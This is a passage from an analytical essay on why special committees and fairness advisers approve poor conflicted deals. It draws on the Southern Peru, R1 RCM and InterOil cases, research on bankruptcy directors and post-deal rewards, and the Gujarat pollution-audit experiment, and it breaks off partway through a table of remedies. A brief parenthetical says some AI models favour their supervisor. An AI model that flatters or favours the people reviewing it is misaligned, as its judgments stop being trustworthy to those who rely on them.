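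The buyers of R1 RCM, which handles billing for hospitals, failed to end a lawsuit in October 2026 after arguing over whether they had controlled the company. The investment firms TowerBrook and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice agreed to buy R1 in 2024 for $14.30 a share, or $8.9 billion including debt, according to HFMA's *Ascension's investment in R1 RCM pays off with $1.1 billion valuation* (2024). TowerBrook already owned part of R1 through a joint vehicle with Ascension, a hospital group that was also R1's largest customer.

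Bloomberg Law's *TowerBrook, Ascension Sued by Funds Over $9 Billion R1 RCM Deal* (2025) reported on a lawsuit in which pension funds alleged that TowerBrook and Ascension had forced through a low price by using a 35.6% stake, veto rights, influence over the board and threats based on Ascension's business as a customer. If the allegations are true, R1's directors faced a situation like that of Lynch's committee, because the company could have lost its biggest customer if they had said no.

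TowerBrook and Ascension replied that they did not control R1. The judge disagreed and let the claim proceed, finding that the joint vehicle was a controlling shareholder although it owned less than one-third of the voting shares, according to Law360's *Delaware Chancery Keeps $8.9B R1 RCM Buyout Claim Alive*. Under Section 144, approval by disinterested directors can be enough when a buyout involves no controlling shareholder, but a going-private deal with one needs both a committee and a vote. A buyer that wrongly assumes it is not a controlling shareholder may therefore discover after closing that it used too few protections.

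### The case for SB 21 and the case against it

Supporters of SB 21 mainly argue that companies need to know in advance what will protect a deal. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Safe Harbor Procedures for Conflicted Transactions* describes the earlier standards as complex and slow to litigate, with uncertain rewards for obtaining approvals. According to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, the new rules should make planning more flexible and reduce the risk of lawsuits. Law firms that advise companies have an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. In the earlier example, defendants would pay up to $7 million to end a claim worth $1 million, and the company's shareholders may bear some of that cost. A company that can get such a suit dismissed saves most of the money. It may also go ahead with useful deals it would have avoided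 under *Match Group*.

According to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, opponents said the bill was unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. The Supreme Court has settled the constitutional question, but a practical objection remains, which is that fewer people examine what a committee did when lawsuits are dismissed early. At Del Monte, the board's decisions looked reasonable until shareholders obtained internal documents.

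SB 21 also restricts shareholders' access to such documents. The Whole Earth shareholder demanded records under the old law, and a judge ordered the company to produce informal materials about the 18 committee meetings that had no minutes. Shareholders can now usually inspect only formal records, such as minutes, board materials and directors' independence questionnaires. If minutes are missing, a judge can order the nearest equivalent. To get much more, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to show that a committee bargained weakly if its minutes were in order.

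Judges still scrutinize committees' approvals. In October 2026, one barred the internet company Cloudflare from changing its share structure to preserve its founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the special committee had acted to appease the founders. But lawyers can bring such cases only if they find enough evidence at the start. The few rulings so far cannot show how many bad deals go unchallenged, or whether SB 21 deters weak suits more than strong ones.

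The objection is strongest outside going-private deals. For example, a controlling owner might sell the company a building for $10 million too much. Under *Match Group*, he needed both a committee and a shareholder vote to avoid a trial over fairness. Now two directors can approve the purchase without asking the shareholders, and no judge will decide whether the price was fair unless someone can show bad faith, gross negligence, a hidden fact or a disqualifying tie.

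## Why formally independent committees give way

A committee of formally independent directors can still approve a price that its own bankers' figures do not support. A committee at Southern Peru Copper, a mining company listed in New York, did so in 2004.

### Southern Peru

Grupo México owned 54% of Southern Peru's shares and held 63% of the votes. It also owned 99.15% of Minera México, a private mining company. In February 2004 it proposed that Southern Peru buy Minera with newly issued shares worth $3.05 billion at the market price, and in May it raised this to about $3.1 billion. Southern Peru had almost no debt. Minera was in financial difficulty, or only just emerging from it, and had no share price by which to judge its value.

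*Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault* (Holland, 2012), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion on the deal, takes its facts from an earlier trial ruling by Leo Strine. Southern Peru's board formed a committee of four directors. One had a doctorate in finance, one had managed an airline, and its chairman had co-founded an investment bank. The fourth, Harold Handelsman, was a former takeover lawyer who worked for the Pritzker family, which held about 14% of Southern Peru through a company called Cerro. The committee hired Goldman Sachs, the law firm Latham & Watkins and a mining consultant. The shareholder who later sued did not dispute the members' independence.

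The board's resolution gave the committee the "duty and sole purpose" of evaluating the deal and did not expressly allow it to negotiate or look at alternatives. The members negotiated anyway, but they were unsure whether they were allowed to, and they never asked the board for wider powers.

### How the committee closed the gap

Goldman presented its first figures in June. Its DCF valuations of Minera depended heavily on the discount rate, the long-term price of copper, and whether the bankers used Minera management's forecasts or a version the mining consultant had adjusted after visiting the mines.

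| Forecasts | Discount rate | Copper price per pound | Value of Minera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' own | 7.5% | $1.00 | $3.05 billion |
| Adjusted | 7.5% | $1.00 | $2.41 billion |
| Adjusted | 8.5% | $0.90 | $1.7 billion |

Even the most generous assumptions produced a valuation slightly below the asking price. The mid-range figure of $1.7 billion was the natural one to use, since both companies planned on a copper price of $0.90, which was also the median Wall Street forecast. Goldman summed up the deal for the committee as giving stock worth $3.1 billion for a company worth no more than $1.7 billion, but never showed the committee that comparison again.

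Twelve days later, Goldman presented a DCF valuation of Southern Peru itself. The mid-range result was $2.06 billion, although the company's market value was $3.19 billion. Handelsman testified that this left the committee "somewhat comforted". If Southern Peru's shares were worth only 65% of their market price, the $3.1 billion in shares it would give for Minera counted as only $2 billion. This shrank the gap between what Southern Peru would give and get from $1.4 billion to about $0.3 billion, although Minera was worth no more than before.

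The committee and Goldman then adopted "relative" valuation, comparing the two companies' DCF values and expressing the result in Southern Peru shares. On the June figures, Minera was worth 83% as much as Southern Peru. By that logic, Southern Peru could pay 83% of its own market value, or $2.6 billion in stock, for a company the same bankers valued at $1.7 billion.

That was still too little for Grupo México, and in July the highest result from this method was 71.3 million shares, then worth $2.87 billion. Goldman also compared the companies' EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). It took the multiple of earnings at which investors valued Southern Peru and applied it to Minera, despite Minera's troubles. In the final presentation, multiples of 2004 earnings supported at most 56 million shares. Multiples of forecast 2005 earnings supported 53 million to 73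 million, which included the agreed price of 67.2 million. Goldman got that range by using multiples of 5.6 to 6.5, although the median among its chosen comparable companies was 4.8.

The defendants had a reasonable argument for relative valuation. If investors expected copper to sell for more than $0.90 a pound, the DCF valuations of both companies were too low, and comparing one with the other would cancel out the error. The defendants' expert calculated that a copper price of $1.30 would explain Southern Peru's share price and also make Minera worth more than $3.7 billion.

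Strine accepted that the method was valid but did not accept that the bankers had applied it evenly. Minera's forecasts included improvements that made it a more attractive purchase, and Southern Peru's did not. He found no credible evidence that anyone had contemplated a copper price of $1.30 at the time. Southern Peru could also have sold its shares for cash at the market price, regardless of the bankers' valuation. If the committee believed that investors were overpaying for the shares, it could have asked Grupo México to buy Southern Peru at a premium, or used the shares to buy Minera for what Minera was worth.

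Strine concluded that Southern Peru's committee had a "controlled mindset", meaning it looked for ways to justify the controlling shareholder's deal instead of testing whether to do it. He thought the members were competent and may have had good intentions. A committee can bargain badly without a controlled mindset, for example by giving in too early. The clearest sign of that mindset in this case is that the committee changed how it measured the price after its original measure showed the price was too high.

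### From the agreement to the judgment

In July the committee offered 52 million shares. Grupo México asked for more than 80 million, then came down to 67 million in August. The committee then proposed 64 million, with a majority-of-the-minority vote and a right for either side to walk away if Southern Peru's share price moved by more than 20%. By 8 October the committee had given up all three terms. It justified the higher price partly by having Southern Peru first pay a $100 million special dividend, which would reduce the value of each share the company handed over.

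The committee approved the deal on 21 October, after Goldman gave its fairness opinion. Goldman's presentation that day contained no separate valuation of Minera. Spreadsheets that came to light during the lawsuit suggest the bank's mid-range figure had fallen to $1.25 billion.

| Date | Goldman's mid-range value of Minera | Price in Southern Peru stock |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion (asked) |
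| July 2004 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion (committee's offer) |
| October 2004 | $1.25 billion | $3.1 billion (agreed) |
| April 2005 | No new valuation | $3.75 billion (paid) |

The price rose after October because the agreement fixed the number of shares, not their value. Southern Peru's 2004 EBITDA also beat the figure Goldman had used by 37%, while Minera's came in slightly below forecast. Both changes made the deal worse for Southern Peru, but the committee did not ask Goldman to update its opinion before shareholders voted in March 2005. Handelsman called someone at the bank to ask whether the deal was still fair, but Strine did not accept this as a request for a new analysis.

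Holland gives no clear reason for the omission. Part of the reason may be that the agreement let the committee withdraw its recommendation but not cancel the deal. Withdrawing might still have mattered, because the deal needed the votes of two-thirds of all the shares, and Grupo México could not reach that without either Cerro or another large shareholder, Phelps Dodge. Cerro had agreed to vote whichever way the committee recommended. Phelps Dodge had said that it intended to vote yes in view of the committee's recommendation, but had not promised to vote no if the committee changed its mind. If Goldman's opinion had been less favourable, the committee would have had to decide whether to use this leverage.

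Cerro also had its own reason to want the deal. It hoped to sell its stake, but securities rules limited how fast it could do so unless Southern Peru registered the shares, and Grupo México controlled that decision. Handelsman negotiated registration with Grupo México while negotiating the merger for the committee. Cerro got its registration rights the day the committee approved the merger. Handelsman abstained from that vote at Goldman's last-minute suggestion. Strine did not find that Handelsman had acted in bad faith, but thought Cerro's wish to sell had made him less effective.

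More than 90% of the shareholders' votes favoured the deal. Strine gave this little weight because the deal did not depend on the minority's approval and the company had misled shareholders about important facts, according to *In re S. Peru Copper Corp. S’holder Derivative Litig*, a summary of the trial ruling by the law firm Potter Anderson.

To set the damages, Strine estimated what Southern Peru would have paid after fair bargaining. He averaged three values for Minera:

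- $2.452 billion from a DCF valuation
- $2.388 billion from the committee's July offer of 52 million shares, at the October share price
- $2.45 billion from comparable companies, including a typical takeover premium

The average was $2.43 billion, and Grupo México's 99.15% share of that was $2.409 billion. Southern Peru had paid with stock worth $3.756 billion at closing, so it had overpaid by $1.347 billion. (Potter Anderson gives $1.263 billion, the figure from the original October 2011 ruling, which used a lower value for the stock.) Simple interest since 2005 added about $685 million, bringing the judgment to $2.03 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in August 2012, along with a fee of more than $304 million for the shareholder's lawyers.

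Grupo México's subsidiary and the directors affiliated with Grupo México had to pay, but the committee's members did not, because Southern Peru's charter waived damages for carelessness and Strine had dismissed the claims against them before trial. The judgment gave controlling shareholders a strong reason to want a committee that bargains properly, but gave committee members much less reason to bargain hard.

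A committee empowered only to evaluate a deal would not qualify for Delaware's current safe harbor, but one with full powers might qualify even if it had a controlled mindset. Strine identified that mindset by comparing Goldman's successive presentations after a full trial, and a safe harbor can now prevent such a trial.

### Directors appointed by the people they investigate

Grupo México had nominated three of the committee's four members. The fourth, Handelsman, owed his seat to Cerro and still gave way, so the case provides little evidence about whether it matters who appoints a director. Research on bankruptcies provides more evidence.

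When an American company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, its board usually stays in charge while the company renegotiates its debts. Unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets, typically have the most to lose. The company may have legal claims against its owner, for example over large dividends it paid before it failed. A board that the owner chose cannot credibly decide whether to pursue those claims, so it often brings in new directors and presents them to the court as independent.

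*The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2022) studied 454 large companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. The share that claimed to have an independent director rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. Most of the companies that used these "bankruptcy directors" had a controlling shareholder, often a private-equity firm. Where companies disclosed how the directors were chosen, shareholders had usually picked them, often on the advice of the company's lawyers.

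Fifteen directors held 252 independent directorships between them, and two law firms represented 47% of the bankrupt companies on whose boards those directors sat. A bankruptcy directorship is short, so the director soon needs another one, and the same owners and law firms will influence who gets it. Ellias and colleagues call the resulting pressure "auditioning bias".

They found that unsecured creditors recovered about 20 cents less per dollar owed when a company had a bankruptcy director, after adjusting for its debts, industry and other characteristics. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 4 to 36 cents, and it covers only the 193 companies with enough data. Without the adjustments, creditors recovered 28 cents on the dollar with a bankruptcy director and 37 cents without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

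The authors say they cannot rule out another explanation, that companies with bankruptcy directors are more deeply insolvent. They adjusted for the ratio of debts to assets, but that ratio is only a rough measure of a failing company's condition, and they could not measure disputes among creditors or trouble with regulators. They also found no further drop in recoveries when the directors had investigated claims against insiders, which is where favouring the owner should cost creditors most, though companies may not have disclosed every investigation. The authors argue that their result at least shifts the burden of proof to the directors' defenders. The result gives creditors good reason to be suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the directors caused the losses.

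The case of the shoe retailer Payless shows how a director could cause such losses. Payless had paid its private-equity owners $350 million in dividends before it filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Creditors' claims to that money depended mainly on whether Payless was insolvent when it paid. Charles Cremens, the bankruptcy director, reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed twelve witnesses, but he did not hire a solvency expert, and he objected when the creditors tried to hire their own. His lawyers said he saw himself as a kind of mediator. The creditors settled for $21 million, or 6% of the dividends. That was fair if they had a 6% chance of winning everything in court, but far too low if their chance was closer to 60%. A solvency analysis would have helped them estimate that chance.

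Defenders say that bankruptcy directors bring expertise, shorten cases and head off weak lawsuits. Ellias and colleagues found that cases with these directors were not significantly shorter and did not draw fewer objections from creditors, though they concede they may have measured the wrong things.

In the review *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance*, the bankruptcy lawyer Selbst (2026) defends the use of bankruptcy directors on the basis of directors' duties. The court in *Van Gorkom* held directors liable for deciding without informing themselves, and directors who have never handled an insolvency can respond by adding colleagues who have. Selbst also argues that the best-known cases do not show that bankruptcy directors harm creditors in general, and that judges do not always defer to them. At the retailer Neiman Marcus, a bankruptcy director resigned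 after a contentious hearing about his investigation of the private-equity owners.

But Selbst also explains how even a poor investigation can weaken creditors' position. Creditors who want to sue on the company's behalf must usually show that the board was wrong to refuse. They can point to the conflict of interest if the owner's allies on the board refused, but if a bankruptcy director investigated and then refused, creditors have to show that the investigation was inadequate. At the publisher Cengage Learning, a director finished investigating the owner before the bankruptcy filing, when creditors did not yet have an official committee to do its own investigation.

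### Rewards after the deal

Checks of a director's past and present ties can miss the influence of possible future rewards. Da Lin's *Beyond Beholden* (2019) argues that a controlling shareholder can win a director's cooperation with the prospect of a seat on another board.

Lin examined 88 buyouts of minority shareholders between 2000 and 2014 and the 222 directors who served on the committees that negotiated them. Of these directors, 45 (20%) had also been directors or senior executives at another company that the same owner controlled or influenced, and 25 of the 45 gained a new position of this kind after the buyout. The rewards depend on what the owner has to offer. Among committee members who dealt with an individual owner of several public companies, 44% had such a tie.

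One of Lin's examples is the M&F Worldwide buyout, whose committee became the model for Delaware's more lenient treatment. Three months after the deal closed, the committee's chairman, Paul Meister, was invited to join the board of Scientific Games, in which the buyer, Ronald Perelman, held 34%. In 2014 Meister became president of Perelman's holding company. Another committee member joined the board of Revlon, also a Perelman company, within a year of the buyout. The shareholders who sued did not challenge Meister's independence. Lin suggests this may be because he formed these ties only after the deal.

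Even a modest chance of a reward could matter to a director. Suppose a new seat pays $250,000 a year for six years, or $1.5 million in total. Across Lin's whole sample, 25 of 222 directors, or 11%, gained a new position after the deal. An 11% chance of $1.5 million is worth $165,000 on average, which is more than the bonuses Whole Earth's committee members received. If refusing the deal would end that chance, a director who refuses gives up $165,000 in expected pay.

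Lin's figures do not show that the rewarded directors had bargained badly. Her sample contains only completed buyouts, so she could not compare the careers of directors who approved a deal with those of directors who blocked one. She also did not test whether minority shareholders received lower prices when committee members later got new positions. An owner might rehire directors because he had seen their ability in the negotiations. But she counted mainly positions at public companies, so she probably missed some rewards.

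A director may also gain from a reputation for toughness. Jiang and Wan studied how independent directors voted at Chinese companies from 2004 to 2012 and found that those who dissented went on to gain more outside directorships and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Other research found that Chinese directors who publicly objected lost board seats. Lin describes the American evidence as mixed too. Toughness should help a director most when other companies' shareholders have a say in choosing directors, and least when the same owner decides who gets the next seat.

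### What buyout prices can show about committees

None of this research measures whether a stronger committee gets shareholders a better price. Delaware law once allowed a rough test, because a controlling shareholder could buy out the minority through either a merger or a tender offer made directly to shareholders. Judges reviewed mergers for entire fairness, but they reviewed tender offers much more leniently after the 2001 *Siliconix* ruling. A committee could advise shareholders to reject a tender offer but had no formal power to stop it.

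The law professor Guhan Subramanian reported in 2007 that minority shareholders received less in tender offers than in mergers, as one would expect if a committee's bargaining power comes from its veto. Fernán Restrepo re-examined the question in 2013 and did not find that the more lenient review of tender offers had reliably reduced minority shareholders' gains. In a joint 2015 paper, they found that controlling shareholders used tender offers more after *Siliconix* and less once Delaware judges began to treat tender offers and mergers alike.

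These studies cannot isolate the effect of a committee. Controlling shareholders chose the method, and they may have used tender offers for companies that would have sold for less anyway. Even if the method itself lowered prices, the cause could have been the committee's lack of a veto or the lower risk of a lawsuit. The premium is also a poor measure of fairness when the controlling shareholder can choose the timing. The studies also don't separate committees that bargained hard from those with a controlled mindset. At most, they suggest that a committee's legal power may affect the price.

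### Five causes

A committee can give way because of its mandate, the information it has, how its members were appointed, their social ties, or the effort they have already spent. Fixing one of these causes leaves the others in place.

The mandate is the easiest explanation to check, since anyone can read the board's resolution. At Southern Peru, the narrow mandate helps explain why the committee considered only the deal Grupo México proposed, but not why the members accepted a new way of measuring the price. A committee with no power to negotiate could still have reported that the deal was bad.

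Poor information further weakened the committee's position. Managers under Grupo México's control had prepared the forecasts for Southern Peru, which turned out to be far too low and made the shares the company was giving away look less valuable. But the committee already had enough information in June, when Goldman told it that Southern Peru would give $3.1 billion and get $1.7 billion.

Appointment affects what a director stands to gain or lose by refusing, even if she has full powers and accurate figures. The evidence from bankruptcies and buyouts shows that the incentive is common, but not how often directors act on it. (No one can offer an AI reviewer a board seat, although some AI models favour their supervisor in other ways.)

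Social pressure can influence a director who expects no reward. Lin quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote that it is "almost impossible" for a director to question an acquisition that the chief executive has endorsed, particularly when the chief executive's staff and advisers are present and all support it. Directors who are executives elsewhere may also be lenient with a colleague because they hope for the same treatment from their own boards. A check of a director's finances would not reveal either influence.

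Sunk effort, the wish not to waste months of work by refusing a deal, is the hardest influence to prove. None of the research described here isolates its effect, and a controlled mindset could produce the same behaviour. The timing at Southern Peru is consistent with sunk effort. In late September 2004 the committee was still asking for a lower price, a right to walk away and a minority vote. It gave up all three within about two weeks, in the eighth month of its work.

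## Changing who appoints, pays and can overrule the ratifier

Courts, legislatures and researchers have tried to make ratifiers more reliable by changing how they earn their fees, who chooses them, what they must publish and who can overrule them. Each remedy addresses only some of the reasons banks and committees approve poor deals. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India, in which researchers could check whether the auditors had told the truth.

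### A second opinion for a flat fee

If a board's adviser earns most of its fee only when the deal closes, the board can pay another bank a flat fee for a second opinion. Courts in Yukon, Canada, came close to requiring this after Exxon Mobil agreed to buy InterOil in 2016. InterOil's main asset was a 36.5% interest in an undeveloped gas field in Papua New Guinea.

Exxon offered $45 a share in its own stock, plus a cash payment that depended on the size of the field. Shareholders would get about $7.07 a share for each trillion cubic feet of gas above 6.2 trillion, but nothing for gas beyond 10 trillion. The cap limited the total to about $72 a share, whereas a field of 12 trillion would have brought $86 without it. InterOil's appraisers had raised their estimate from 3.79 trillion in 2008 to 9.98 trillion in 2015, so shareholders would have gained almost nothing from another increase.

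The Court of Appeal of Yukon's *InterOil Corporation v. Mulacek* (2016) recounts that Morgan Stanley called the price fair without giving the contingent payment a specific value. Most of the bank's fee depended on the deal closing, and InterOil did not disclose the amount. The chief executive stood to earn about $35 million. A committee of directors was supposed to oversee the negotiations, but it seems mainly to have received reports from the managers who ran them. Philippe Mulacek, a founder who held 5.5% of the shares, opposed the deal in court. His valuation expert called the price inadequate, and neither company submitted expert evidence in reply.

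In Canada, a judge must find this kind of deal "fair and reasonable" before it can close. The judge who first heard the case wrote that Morgan Stanley's letter contained less information than an ordinary house appraisal. He approved the deal anyway, because 80% of the votes had favoured it. The appeal court reversed him in November 2016, holding that the vote could not serve as a "proxy" for fairness. It accepted that shareholders could choose a safe price over a gamble on the gas field, but held that they first needed to know what they were giving up and what they were getting.

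For the second attempt, Exxon kept the $45 and raised the cap to 11 trillion cubic feet, which added at most $7.07 a share. InterOil hired the bank BMO for a fixed fee, due even if the deal collapsed, to analyse the contingent payment and the effect of the cap. Four independent directors with their own lawyers oversaw the process. This time 91% of the votes favoured the deal, and nobody opposed it in court. The Supreme Court of Yukon (2017) approved it and called a fixed-fee opinion and an independent committee's report a "minimum standard" for such deals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *InterOil deal Canadian court approves acquisition on second attempt* (2017) notes that the fee InterOil would owe Exxon for leaving the deal also rose, from $67 million to $100 million. This change did not help shareholders, because it would have made a rival bid more expensive.

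BMO also found the price fair, so the case does not show that a flat fee leads to a different verdict. Morgan Stanley's failure to value the contingent payment was probably the more serious flaw, and a bank on a flat fee could have failed to value it too. The case is consistent with the American studies, which found little difference between banks on contingent and flat fees. The law firm Davies objected that the appeal court had relied on unchallenged evidence that did not match normal Canadian practice. According to Lexpert's *Supreme Court of Yukon green-lights InterOil purchase by Exxon Mobil*, many commentators think the ruling applies only to deals with similar warning signs.

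A second opinion costs another fee, and InterOil's shareholders waited almost five months between the two court approvals. The board still chooses the second bank, and that bank may hope for more work from the board.

### Directors who answer to the minority

A controlling shareholder who elects every director can decline to renominate one who resists. In the Dole Food case, the controlling shareholder threatened a director who opposed his proposal. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) argues that this power gives directors a reason to please a controlling shareholder even if he never threatens anyone and they have no other tie to him.

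Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that minority shareholders get a say over a few directors, who would take the lead only when the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Lawmakers can divide the power over these directors in many ways, because appointment, reappointment and removal are separate decisions. Bebchuk and Hamdani compare several systems as of 2017, along with the American Stock Exchange's rules, which dated from 1976 and lapsed in the 1980s.

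| System | Appoints | Reappoints | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (normal rule) | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder |
| United Kingdom | Both must agree | Both must agree | Controlling shareholder |
| Israel | Both must agree | Minority | Both must agree |
| American Stock Exchange | Minority | Minority | Minority |

Bebchuk and Hamdani would require the controlling shareholder and the minority shareholders to agree on a new director, but let the minority alone reappoint or remove her. A director who wanted to keep her seat would then have to satisfy the minority. They think a minority veto over appointments is too weak by itself, partly because controlling shareholders know more about the candidates. The British veto was weaker still, because if the minority rejected a candidate, the company could hold an ordinary vote 90 to 120 days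 later, and a controlling shareholder with a majority could win it.

These systems show that the idea is practical, but not that it gets minority shareholders better prices. They also depend on shareholders using their powers. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a study that found minority candidates in 40% of Italian board elections, and another that found Israeli institutional investors not voting on directors even when they could have vetoed them. Critics of the proposal worry that boards will be divided and that minority shareholders will abuse their influence.

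A controlling shareholder could still reward these directors with seats at his other companies, as Lin's research suggests. Minority shareholders can also have conflicts, as Handelsman's employer did at Southern Peru. A director chosen by the minority would therefore also need to be independent of the largest minority shareholders.

### A ruling on independence in advance

Texas took a different approach in 2025 by letting courts check a committee's members before they approve a deal. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) sets out the procedure, which is open to listed companies and others that opt in:

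1. The company asks a court to rule on whether the committee's members are independent and disinterested. It names a lawyer to represent the company and its other shareholders, meaning those who are not on the other side of the deal.
2. It notifies shareholders, who may take part. A listed company can do this through a securities filing.
3. At least ten days later, the court decides who should represent those shareholders. They can object to the company's choice or propose someone else.
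4. The court hears evidence and rules on the directors. Its ruling stands unless someone later presents new facts that prove a director was not independent for a particular deal.

A company benefits by learning early whether it has to replace a director. Shareholders benefit if the hearing exposes a tie that the board missed, but they have little time to look for one and may not know which deal to investigate. The law allows a company to form a committee and ask for a ruling before anyone has proposed a deal. A director who has no ties to a controlling shareholder's other businesses at the time of the ruling may be hoping for a job at one of them six months later.

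The procedure has little public record so far. The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* page lists no ruling on a committee's independence from mid-August to 19 November 2026, though a company could have used the procedure earlier or in another court. Tesla, a Texas corporation, might want such a ruling. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, each formed a special committee to consider closer ties or a merger. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that the companies had not agreed on terms by early December.

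A favourable ruling establishes that the directors have no disqualifying ties, but it doesn't show that they will bargain well. The Southern Peru committee would probably have received such a ruling.

### Publishing an unfavourable report

In the United States, shareholders seldom learn that a bank has refused to support a price. Australian law makes it harder to keep an unfavourable view private. According to the Takeovers Panel's *Guidance Note 18*, the target of a takeover bid must send shareholders an independent expert's report if the bidder already has at least 30% of the votes or if the two companies share a director. The target commissions the report, and some targets obtain one voluntarily.

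Unlike American bankers, Australian experts judge separately whether an offer is fair and whether it is reasonable. An offer is fair if it is worth at least as much as the shares. It is reasonable if it is fair, or if shareholders have other good reasons to accept, for example because no better bid is likely. An expert can therefore tell shareholders that a price is too low but that they should probably take it.

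*The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* (Nguyen, 2018) studied 2,888 transactions from 1991 to 2013. An expert verdict of "neither fair nor reasonable" led bidders to raise the premium by about 5%. If this means five percentage points, a bidder who had offered $13 for a share trading at $10 would raise the offer to $13.50.

Experts presumably reject the lowest offers, which have the most room to rise whatever an expert writes. To separate the effect of the expert's opinion from this one, Nguyen used the Duke case, a court decision that changed experts' effort and attitude to risk. This makes the finding more credible than a simple comparison, although other things may have changed at the same time.

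Shareholders most need the reports when the target is in a weak bargaining position, but Nguyen found that the reports had a smaller effect then. Favourable reports made a deal almost 6% more likely to succeed, but unfavourable ones did not make it significantly less likely. This may be because some bidders raised their offers enough to win shareholders over, and some shareholders sold at a poor price because they feared being left in a company that the bidder would control. *Effect of independent expert reports in Australian takeovers* (Bugeja, 2005) found that bidders revised "not fair" offers more often, but that the increases did not bring prices up to those in takeovers where the law required no report.

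The share of Australian reports that are negative depends on how many offers are poor as well as on how strict the experts are, so it would not show how strict they are. The target's board still chooses the expert, and may prefer a strict one if it wants to resist a bid or a lenient one if it wants to sell.

### A veto for voters who read the same opinion

Delaware's safe harbor for going-private deals requires both a committee and a majority-of-the-minority vote. The vote lets shareholders reject a deal that a weak committee has approved, but it is a useful second check only if they can notice what the committee missed.

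In the earlier example, a strict ratifier's approval raised a shareholder's confidence in a deal from 70% to 88%. If minority voters were just as strict and their mistakes were independent of the committee's, approval by both would raise it to 96%. If voters always followed the committee, it would stay at 88%. If they followed the committee in four deals out of five and judged the fifth for themselves, it would reach only 89%.

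Voters who read one proxy statement, with one set of forecasts and one bank's opinion, are likely to repeat the committee's mistakes. Shareholders approved the Southern Peru deal and the first InterOil deal by large majorities although both companies had left out important information.

Shareholders can only accept or refuse an offer, so even a well-informed vote for a deal doesn't show that they think the price is fair. InterOil's shares traded at $31.65 before the bidding began, so a shareholder could sensibly vote for $45 while believing that better negotiators would have got $55. Traders who buy after the announcement have even more reason to vote yes. Someone who pays $44 for a share in a $45 deal gains $1 if it closes, but could lose about $12 if it fails and the price falls back.

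A veto also gives power to large minority shareholders. If the controlling shareholder owns 60% of the shares, a fund with just over 20% can block the deal alone and might demand something for itself. Smaller funds can do the same if many other shareholders do not vote.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private firm audit their emissions. The plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the client, much as a bank does when it refuses to call a price fair.

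Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- The auditors earned a fixed fee from a central pool.
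- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The research team also took its own measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' accuracy. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the team found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked a number that would pass.

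Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports.

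### What carries over to valuation

The experiment is much stronger evidence than the corporate studies, because the plants that got the reform were chosen at random and the researchers could measure the true values. But they tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. That matters for valuations, which have no equivalent of the engineers' second measurement.

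If an auditor reports particulates just below the limit and an engineer soon afterwards measures twice as much, the difference is unlikely to be an honest disagreement. But two honest bankers can easily differ by enough to change whether an offer counts as fair. In the earlier valuation example, a banker who used a 9% discount rate would find a $15 offer unfair, while one who used 10% would find it fair. A rule that paid bankers for matching a second valuation would reward them for using conventional assumptions, whether or not those were right.

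An examiner can still check parts of the work. She can redo the arithmetic, compare the forecasts with the ones managers gave their lenders, and ask why a bank used a higher discount rate than it did for similar companies. She could also plant invented deals with known flaws to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would be hard with bankers who interview a company's managers, but easier with an AI reviewer.

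Random assignment and central payment work by taking away the client's power to choose and reward the ratifier, so they don't require a true price. Random assignment would also make banks' refusal rates comparable, because no bank would get more than its share of bad deals except by chance. Suppose twenty banks each assess fifty randomly assigned deals, and the average bank refuses 10%. A bank with that refusal rate would have a 0.5% chance of approving all fifty, so a perfect record of approvals would deserve investigation. It would not be proof of leniency, because there is about a 10% chance that at least one of twenty such banks would approve all fifty by luck. The comparison also would not reveal leniency that all the banks shared equally.

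The reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas a fairness opinion goes to a board that may want the deal. If the board can ignore a refusal or order another opinion, assigning the bank at random will achieve much less. Random assignment also requires someone to run the pool and decide which banks are qualified, and it may give a company a bank that knows little about its industry.

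### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-fee second opinion | Bank gains if the deal closes | Board chooses the bank | InterOil, with no clear effect on the verdict |
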